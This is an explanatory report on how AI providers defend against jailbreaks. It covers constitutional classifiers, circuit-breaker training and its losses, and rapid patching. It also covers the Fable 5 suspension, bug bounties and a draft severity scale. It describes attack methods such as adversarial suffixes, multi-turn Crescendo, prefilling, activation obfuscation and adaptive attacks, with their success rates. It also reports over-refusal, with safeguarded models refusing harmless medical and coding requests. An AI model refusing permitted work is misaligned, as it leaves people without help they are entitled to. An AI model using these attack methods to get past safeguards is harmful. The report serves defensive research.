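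The biology rules were even broader at launch, when the classifier blocked almost all biology questions put to Fable 5, including everyday ones about symptoms or lab results. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change, announced on 7 August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which had become Claude Opus 5 by the time of the announcement.

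This is a good example of the flexibility that Sharma and colleagues claimed for written rules. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also published how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change. The company says only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5.1, released in September, still had extra biology and cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

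### Do these defences act on transfer?

The test for a transfer-specific effect is hard to apply here because published red-teaming of constitutional classifiers has mostly measured attackers who could query the target, rather than attackers who only had access to a surrogate model. People in the bug bounties and the public challenge could send a prompt, study the result and try again, usually with help from a grader or its criteria. These exercises also counted the jailbreaks people found without measuring how many the same people would have found against an unprotected model.

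Two results from Sharma and colleagues allow a rough comparison:

| Attack prompts | Without classifiers | With classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreaks, prepared in advance | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| Sample of prompts from the bug bounty | 14% | 0.5% | 96% |

The automated jailbreaks represent an attacker who has only a surrogate model, and the bounty prompts represent one who could query the target. The proportional reductions are almost the same, which suggests general hardening. But the two rows use different classifiers, questions and grading rules. Some of the automated jailbreaks also drew on Anthropic's experience of attacking guarded systems, which an outsider wouldn't have.

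Even so, part of the effect is probably specific to transfer, as it was in the STACK study. A private probe should also be harder to imitate than the simple prompted classifiers in that study. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the effect is specific to transfer for a constitutional classifier or a production probe.

The missing measurement matters less to a provider that only wants to know whether it is safe from transferred attacks. Red-teamers who can query a service can also send it prompts developed on a surrogate, so a surrogate-only attacker with equal skill and effort should do no better than they did. But a surrogate-only attacker may put in more effort, since they can run an automated search for months without the provider noticing, while the successful red-teamers mostly reported working for a few dozen hours.

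## Circuit-breaker training

Unlike an activation probe, which only reads a model's internal state, circuit-breaker training alters that state so that the model's output becomes incoherent once it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Several of them worked at Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and the lead author, Andy Zou, also led the 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes.

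Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if a prompt gets around the refusal. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data, which often does little against new ones. Zou and colleagues designed circuit-breaker training to target the harmful answer itself. They argued that the internal representation behind the answer doesn't depend on the attack used, so a model that can't sustain that representation should resist attacks nobody has thought of yet. Developers would then need to cover the kinds of harmful output, which are far fewer than the prompts that might lead to them. Later tests have cast considerable doubt on the claim that the representation is independent of the attack.

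### Representation rerouting, step by step

The paper's main technique is representation rerouting. It uses two copies of the model, a frozen original $\mathcal{M}$ and a copy $\mathcal{M}_{cb}$ that training changes through small added matrices called adapters. It also uses two sets of text:

- The circuit-breaker set contains harmful material. An uncensored model wrote short harmful requests and answers, and the researchers removed any that closely resembled the test questions.
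- The retain set contains text the model should go on handling as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers adjusted its training data. In some circuit-breaker examples, they deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer, so that training would act on the states the model enters after it fails to refuse. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

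At each step, both copies process a harmful example $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$. Write $\text{rep}(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss penalises only positive similarity to the original harmful representation. The retain loss is the distance that a harmless representation has moved:

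$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert \text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

Training lowers a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change over the $T$ training steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Early in training, nearly all the weight is on disrupting harmful representations, but by the last step the two weights are equal. For Llama 3, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 and $T$ to 150.

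Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the frozen model represents a harmful answer as (3, 4) and a harmless one as (2, 1). The values of the new representations below are invented.

| Step | New harmful representation | $\mathcal{L}_s$ | New harmless representation | $\mathcal{L}_r$ | Weights $c_s$, $c_r$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 10, 0 | 10 |
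| 75 | (5, 0) | 0.6 | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | 7.5, 2.5 | 5.75 |
| 150 | (4, −3) | 0 | (2.06, 1.08) | 0.1 | 5, 5 | 0.5 |

At step 75, the cosine is (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.6. At step 150, the new harmful representation is at right angles to the old one, so the rerouting loss is zero. Moving it further, to (0, −5), would give a cosine of −0.8, but the loss would still be zero because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

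A representation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers per token, which leaves a vast number of directions at right angles to the original, and the loss doesn't determine which one the model uses. Under attack, the trained model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

The procedure needs little compute. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20, used 16 examples per step, and finished in 20 minutes on one GPU.

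### The results in 2024

The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and checked its automatic grader's results by hand. They used nine attacks, none of which the training had specifically covered. The table shows success rates for some of them.

| Attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
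| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Suffix optimised on the target | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompt refined using the target's answers | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Answer started for the model | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Numbers fed straight into the network | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average, all nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

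Circuit-breaker training barely changed ordinary ability. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions in conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. An adversarially trained Mistral did worse on both ability and resistance to attacks. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 6.00, and its average attack success rate was 31.7%.

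In a model that accepts images, the method also cut the success rate of optimised attack images from 91% to 14%. In a test where an attacker forced an AI agent to begin a harmful action, it cut the agent's compliance rate from 82% to 14%.

Protection depended on which harms the circuit-breaker training set covered. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted requests in that category best, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. A provider therefore can't assume that training against fraud will also protect against requests about weapons.

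Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data, with thresholds that gave about the same rate of mistaken refusals. Across five settings, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the better probe and to 3.1% with rerouting. Probing the representations therefore gave most of the benefit of rerouting them, although the attackers in that test didn't know about the probe.

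### Stronger white-box attacks

Zou and colleagues call the attack that feeds numbers directly into the network unrealistically strong. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved this attack and raised its success rate on the two models from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%. The improved attack also reached 100% on the other models they tested, so circuit breakers did no worse than the alternatives. But the original results had greatly overstated circuit breakers' resistance to this kind of attack.

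Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistic against closed models. They thank the original authors for their help, and there doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports a similar result with a 95% success rate and suggests the attack keeps the model's activations from looking harmful, so the scrambling never starts.

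A re-evaluation by Thompson and Sklar, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), also found the Llama 3 version highly vulnerable to a white-box search that produces readable prompts. They called it moderately vulnerable to a simpler change in the attacker's objective, and commenters on the paper's LessWrong version argued about this second finding. One critic pointed out that it rested on a single example and said that the important question was how much extra work the defence causes an attacker. A defender replied that robustness is about the worst case, so one example counts. A single success does disprove a claim that the model can't produce harmful output, but a provider with other safeguards also benefits from making each success slower and harder to get.

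*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) matters more for closed models, because its attack, which uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the defence, reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The paper compares this failure with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training against attacks optimised during training gave real robustness. Circuit-breaker training in its original form uses no attacks, but its developers chose its settings by testing against fixed attacks.

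Success rates can overstate how much usable material these attacks obtain. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that one strong attack scored well against a circuit-breaker model under the HarmBench grader, but that the answers often broke down into stuttering and were mostly unusable.

### Conversations with several turns

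Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one prompt and gets one answer, but real users can send follow-up prompts. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 through a chat interface. They used 240 HarmBench requests, and each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. An answer counted as harmful only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o agreed that it was.

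| Defended model | At least one of six automated attacks succeeds | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, a form of refusal training | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, Gray Swan's closed model | 0% (original paper's tests) | 70.4% |

Of the four defences, circuit breakers held up best against human attackers, but people still defeated them on half the requests, and a successful attack took 14 minutes on average. About 92% of successful attacks across the four defences needed more than one turn. The automated tests ranked Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods, above circuit breakers alone, but it did worse against human attackers.

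Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025) looked inside the model to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They automated Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, only slightly less often than against the ordinary version.

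They then trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless representations, and it was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. They took harmful answers from five successful conversations and had the model process each one after different amounts of the preceding conversation. As they included more turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, even though the answer did not change. When a blunt request came before the answer instead, the answer's representation moved back towards the harmful examples.

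This result is evidence against the premise that a model represents a harmful answer the same way however the attacker got it. The training disrupts the representations that harmful answers have in the circuit-breaker set, but the same words can have a different representation in another conversation. Five conversations with one small model can't show how general the problem is, but the result fits what the human red-teamers found.

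### Mistaken refusals and later variants

Adding multi-turn examples to the circuit-breaker training set makes the model much better at resisting multi-turn attacks, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures both effects on Llama 3 8B and compares the results with those of a new variant of the method.

| Test | Original model | Circuit breakers with multi-turn examples | X-Boundary |
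|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Crescendo | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 8% | 36% | 8% |
| Harmless requests refused, PHTest | 13.7% | 52% | 28.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 79.1% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

Lu and colleagues trace the refusals to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug. The original model represents these questions much like harmful ones, and rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary adds a third loss, which pushes the two groups apart:

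$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_{\text{refusal}}),\ \text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_{\text{borderline}}))\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{borderline}}$ is a harmless question on a sensitive subject, paired with a helpful answer, and $x_{\text{refusal}}$ is a refusal of a harmful request. The loss includes refusals because most harmful representations end up near those of refusals after training.

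Early tests disagreed about how much circuit-breaker training increased over-refusal. Zou and colleagues used 500 real requests from WildChat and found that refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Thompson and Sklar used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, and saw a rise from 4% to 38.5%. A rerun on WildChat gave results similar to the original, so the difference comes from the prompts. The WildChat figures better reflect how often an average user would notice the change, though OR-Bench is more relevant to someone like a nurse or a security engineer.

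In one example from the LessWrong discussion, the model refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law", which suggests it was reacting to individual words. But it also refused harmful requests that contained no suspicious words, including some translated into French, so it wasn't only matching keywords. Even one of the critics in the discussion called the method a major step forward.

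Circuit breakers do better in other comparisons. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 refused 16.5% of harmless test prompts, the lowest rate among five defences; the highest was 39.5%. On Mistral, circuit breakers refused 27%, compared with 8.5% for the paper's own method. The rates vary so much with the model, training data and test prompts that a provider would have to measure them on its own traffic.

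Simko and colleagues changed the losses more thoroughly. They point out that the original ones don't keep harmful representations away from harmless ones and don't gather the harmful ones together. In the two-dimensional example, nothing would stop the harmful representation from ending up beside some other harmless one. Their replacement for the rerouting loss is a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

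$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

The old harmful representation is $h$, the new one is $h'$, and $p$ is the average of the new harmful representations. The loss reaches zero once $h'$ is closer to $p$ than to $h$ by at least the margin $m$. A corresponding loss keeps harmless representations near their old positions and away from $p$.

Simko and colleagues also trained a small attack module inside the network to produce harmful representations that are hard to recognise, and updated it as the defence improved. This is closer to the kind of training that *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends. They report that on Llama 3, the success rate of attacks that feed numbers into the network fell from 29% to 5%. It is unclear how well the variant would resist a patient human attacker.

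### Closed products and open models

Gray Swan is the only closed provider that clearly says it uses circuit breakers. It offered Cygnet, built on Llama 3 8B, through a chat interface and an API. The evaluations above don't identify a larger provider that uses the method.

A provider also has to decide what happens after the circuit breaker triggers. Cygnet's chat interface ended the conversation, but its API let users continue. Li and colleagues counted only successes before the first trigger in their 70.4%. Including later successes raised the rate to 77.5%.

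Circuit-breaker training changes the model's parameters, so it also protects an open-weight model that someone runs without classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that it complements removing dangerous biology from a model's training data. A model that never learned the material can still use it when a prompt supplies it, and circuit breakers helped prevent that.

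However, anyone who has the model's parameters can train the protection away. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a few examples for at most 16 steps reversed nearly all the unlearning methods it tested, which are closely related to circuit breakers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the most fine-tuning any method has been independently confirmed to resist is several hundred steps. A closed provider avoids this problem as long as it keeps its parameters private and controls any fine-tuning it offers.

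### Does the training act on transfer?

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers as general hardening, but the training could also make a target represent harm less like a surrogate does. A suffix tuned on the surrogate may depend on that similarity. Circuit-breaker training pushes a model's harmful representations away from its own earlier ones, which may or may not take them further from a surrogate's. AnchorRep deliberately pushes them away from those of a second model. The retain loss in circuit-breaker training preserves harmless representations, so a similarity measure based on harmless prompts, like the one Angell and colleagues used, might hardly change.

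The original results provide a rough test for a transfer-specific effect because one of the nine attacks, TAP-Transfer, replays fluent prompts developed on another model.

| Attack | Access to the target | Reduction on Mistral | Reduction on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP-Transfer | None | 80% (from 85.8% to 17.5%) | 88% (from 17.4% to 2.1%) |
| PAIR, which refines prompts using the target's answers | Queries | 66% (from 69.5% to 23.3%) | 60% (from 18.7% to 7.5%) |
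| Optimised suffix | Parameters | 87% (from 88.7% to 11.2%) | 94% (from 44.5% to 2.5%) |

Circuit breakers seem to defend mainly against transferred attacks. The reduction for transferred prompts falls between the other two on both models, which suggests general hardening, but the test requires attackers with access to adapt to the defence, and those who did so later succeeded much more often. The adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded every time, so the training can't have reduced its success rate at all. Crescendo's success rate also fell little, while the drop is far larger for an attacker who only replays old prompts.

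That conclusion is too strong, because the transferred prompts were also a weaker kind of attack. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that suffixes developed on another model can succeed against models with circuit breakers.

None of these studies separates the two effects. To do so, researchers would have to run the same attack method both on a surrogate and directly on the target, before and after circuit-breaker training. They could also measure whether the training made the target's harmful representations less similar to the surrogate's. Until someone does this, a closed provider can expect circuit breakers to stop most ready-made prompts, but shouldn't count on them against an attacker who can hold a long conversation with the model.

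## Rapid patching after a jailbreak is found

Some attacks get past every defence described so far. When that happens, a closed provider can update its service, and every user's next request goes through the updated version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version too, but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

### From report to release

A classifier is usually the easiest part of the service to patch. It is smaller than the main model, so it takes less time to retrain, and changing it doesn't alter the main model's answers to the requests it lets through. A typical patch goes through seven steps:

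1. The provider learns of the jailbreak from an outside report or from its own monitoring.
2. Engineers reproduce it. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they run it repeatedly to see how often it works and on which requests.
3. They rate its severity, which determines how urgently they need to act.
4. They turn the few examples they have into a large set of training examples.
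5. They retrain the classifier on that set, mixed with harmless requests.
6. They run the new classifier on ordinary requests to count false positives, and adjust its threshold if there are too many.
7. They install it on the provider's servers, where it applies to every user at once.

The early steps depend on stored conversations. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so it could study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy hurts the company with customers.

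A fixed transferred prompt is easy to block after someone has used it. An attacker with a universal suffix adds the same string to every request, so even a plain text search would find it. Once the provider blocks that string, it stops working at once for everyone who copied it from a paper or a forum.

Patching a closed model doesn't change the open-weight surrogate used to develop the attack, so the attacker can run the search again from a different starting point and get a different suffix. A patch that blocks one string gives little protection unless it also blocks the strings the attacker is likely to find next.

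### The rapid-response experiment

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples, rather than looking for a defence that never fails. They noted that people had publicly broken even strong defences, including circuit breakers, within hours of release.

Their main technique is jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. If the observed prompt hides a question about fraud in a short story, the new ones might hide questions about theft or forgery in other stories. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy.

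The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies, including automated prompt refinement, multi-turn conversations, and encoded text. For each strategy, they prepared one set of prompts to learn from and two to test on. One test set used the same strategy, and the other used an altered version, such as text encoded in a different way. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set.

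The researchers protected three models, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, with Llama Guard 2 as the input classifier. They then compared five ways to use the proliferated examples:

| Method | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the input classifier on them | Best on both test sets, with very few extra refusals |
| Text patterns | Writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
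| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered strategies |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five examples most similar to each new prompt | Lost less of its effect on altered strategies |
| Defensive text | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Gained little from more examples |

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on altered ones, so about one in 16 of the altered attacks that had previously worked still did.

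Most of the improvement came from proliferation. When the researchers trained the guard on only the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the two test sets. With all 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model tested than with the weakest.

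Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before the patch, so the gain didn't come from blocking more requests overall. However, they measured refusals on requests from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples, and they acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain the low refusal rate. The guard could refuse more harmless requests from people whose requests differ from those in WildChat, such as some programmers or nurses.

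The experiment also assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. That is reasonable for plain text, but disguised answers that are hard for output classifiers to catch could also escape a later review, leaving the provider with no example to learn from. The researchers also prepared the test prompts in advance, so no attacker could study the updated guard and adapt to it. They warn that attackers who know how the response system works may be able to design strategies against it.

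Patching works best when a single failure does little damage. The provider has time to notice and respond if an attacker needs days of help from the model, but a patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

Mrinank Sharma, one of the researchers, went on to lead the first paper on constitutional classifiers, which apply much the same idea before launch.

### How much a patch costs the attacker

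The experiment counted examples and didn't measure hours, but a rough calculation can combine the two. Suppose a new jailbreak works for $L$ days before the provider patches it. The attacker then starts looking for a replacement, which would take $S$ days if the patch had blocked only the old prompt. If the patch also blocks a fraction $g$ of the possible replacements, the attacker has to try more of them, and the search takes $S/(1-g)$ days. The share of time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

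$$\frac{L}{L + S/(1-g)}$$

The table uses an invented search time of seven days. For the patch that generalises, it applies the 93.6% reduction on altered attacks, which lengthens the search to about 109 days.

| Time to patch | Patch blocks only the old prompt | Patch also blocks 93.6% of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 67% | 11% |
| 1 day | 13% | 0.9% |

In this example, a slow patch that generalises does about as well as a fast one that doesn't. Real attackers may do better than either column suggests. Someone with a surrogate can prepare dozens of prompts in advance and switch to the next one as soon as a patch arrives. Because this attacker doesn't need to search for a new prompt, patching quickly is little help unless the patch also blocks most of the unused prompts.

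The attacker can also lengthen $L$ by using the jailbreak rarely, or only on requests that look routine to a monitor. Posting the jailbreak online shortens $L$.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government treated one jailbreak as a matter of national security. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with a wide safety margin in its cybersecurity classifiers. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

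On Friday 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

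Anthropic objected the same day. It said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

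The company also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the government applied the same standard to all frontier developers. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Outside commentators also criticised the order. In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise described the jailbreak as narrow and said that no good policy gets announced just after 5 p.m. on a Friday.

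Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these findings are correct, an attacker who wanted only those vulnerabilities and that exploit could have used Kimi K2.7 instead of breaking Fable 5's safeguards.

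That comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Whether the technique was dangerous also depends on what it would have found in other code, where Fable 5's greater ability might have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber capabilities unique to the underlying model and involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic also classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The safeguards therefore appear to have failed, even if the attacker gained nothing from it.

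The government's position is less clear because its letter gave little detail. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" in negotiations. The letter also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for assessing AI models' security. The article describes the new safeguards as a response to a cybersecurity risk that the Amazon researchers had identified, but Anthropic maintained that the technique had given attackers nothing new.

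Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in a very small fraction of the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase and said it would continue refining the classifier.

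The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

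The 99% figure is similar to what Peng and colleagues found for attacks that use an observed strategy. It applies only to the specific technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop an altered version. Peng and colleagues' best guard did worse against altered attacks. The eighteen days between the order and the end of the controls are also a poor guide to how quickly a provider can train a patch, because negotiation took up some of that time and no users could reach the model in the meantime.

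### Bug bounties and disputes over severity

The Amazon researchers found the technique before any known attacker used it. Bug bounties make such early discovery more likely. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports from security researchers. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

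Peng and colleagues also recommend bounties, assuming that most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. This assumption seems fairly accurate for prompts written by hand for a chat interface, but it may be less accurate for attacks by a well-funded group that spends months searching on surrogate models, because few bounty hunters would put in the same effort.

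Reporting a jailbreak can also be frustrating, according to Adam Gleave's article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, the group behind the STACK study. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, but its experience of reporting jailbreaks has still been uneven. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The article says that among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

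A provider that receives many reports needs a consistent way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, developed a scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, to sort the hundreds of submissions it receives each month. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* adds seven scoring attributes for kinds of harm that earlier versions missed, and connects the system to two widely used open-source testing tools, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Providers can use tools like these to rerun old attacks after each update and see whether any work again.

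### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic thought it was minor, the government thought it serious enough to justify export controls, and they had no common standard for rating severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the publication of an early version on 3 July.

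The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
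| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

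Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. Capability gain is low if the attacker must be an expert hacker to tell which of the model's answers are good. A jailbreak that is very hard to perform but gives excellent results would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. The people rating the jailbreak can raise that level if they think it's too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. This rule would help with one of Gleave's complaints, since a developer couldn't declare a finding less serious than its score. The developer could still argue for lower scores on the individual axes.

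If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, rating stops at CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing. The same jailbreak would have rated higher in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw.

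By the same logic, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0 if its effects were limited to the vulnerabilities that Anthropic tested on weaker models. Someone who thought it could uncover harder flaws in other code would rate it higher. The scale therefore narrows the two sides' dispute but doesn't settle it. A jailbreak's rating also depends on what open-weight models can do. As they improve, jailbreaks that unlock the same capabilities in closed models will rate lower, because attackers could get those capabilities without a jailbreak.

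The draft allows a higher level if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, for instance because it exploits a basic capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Two jailbreaks with identical scores can therefore get different levels if a quick classifier update will stop one but the other will remain usable for months. The draft also allows a higher level if several open jailbreaks are much more dangerous in combination, or if a single output is severe enough to require a response by itself.

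The no-fix rule could matter for transferred attacks. If similar training gives many models the same weakness, blocking the known prompts would not remove it, and attackers could keep finding new prompts on a surrogate. The discoverability score should also be high in this case. Even if a specific suffix is secret, the technique is effectively public if published search code and a free model reliably produce similar suffixes.

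The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams use them because a severe flaw that nobody exploits may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals use every day. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by including ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

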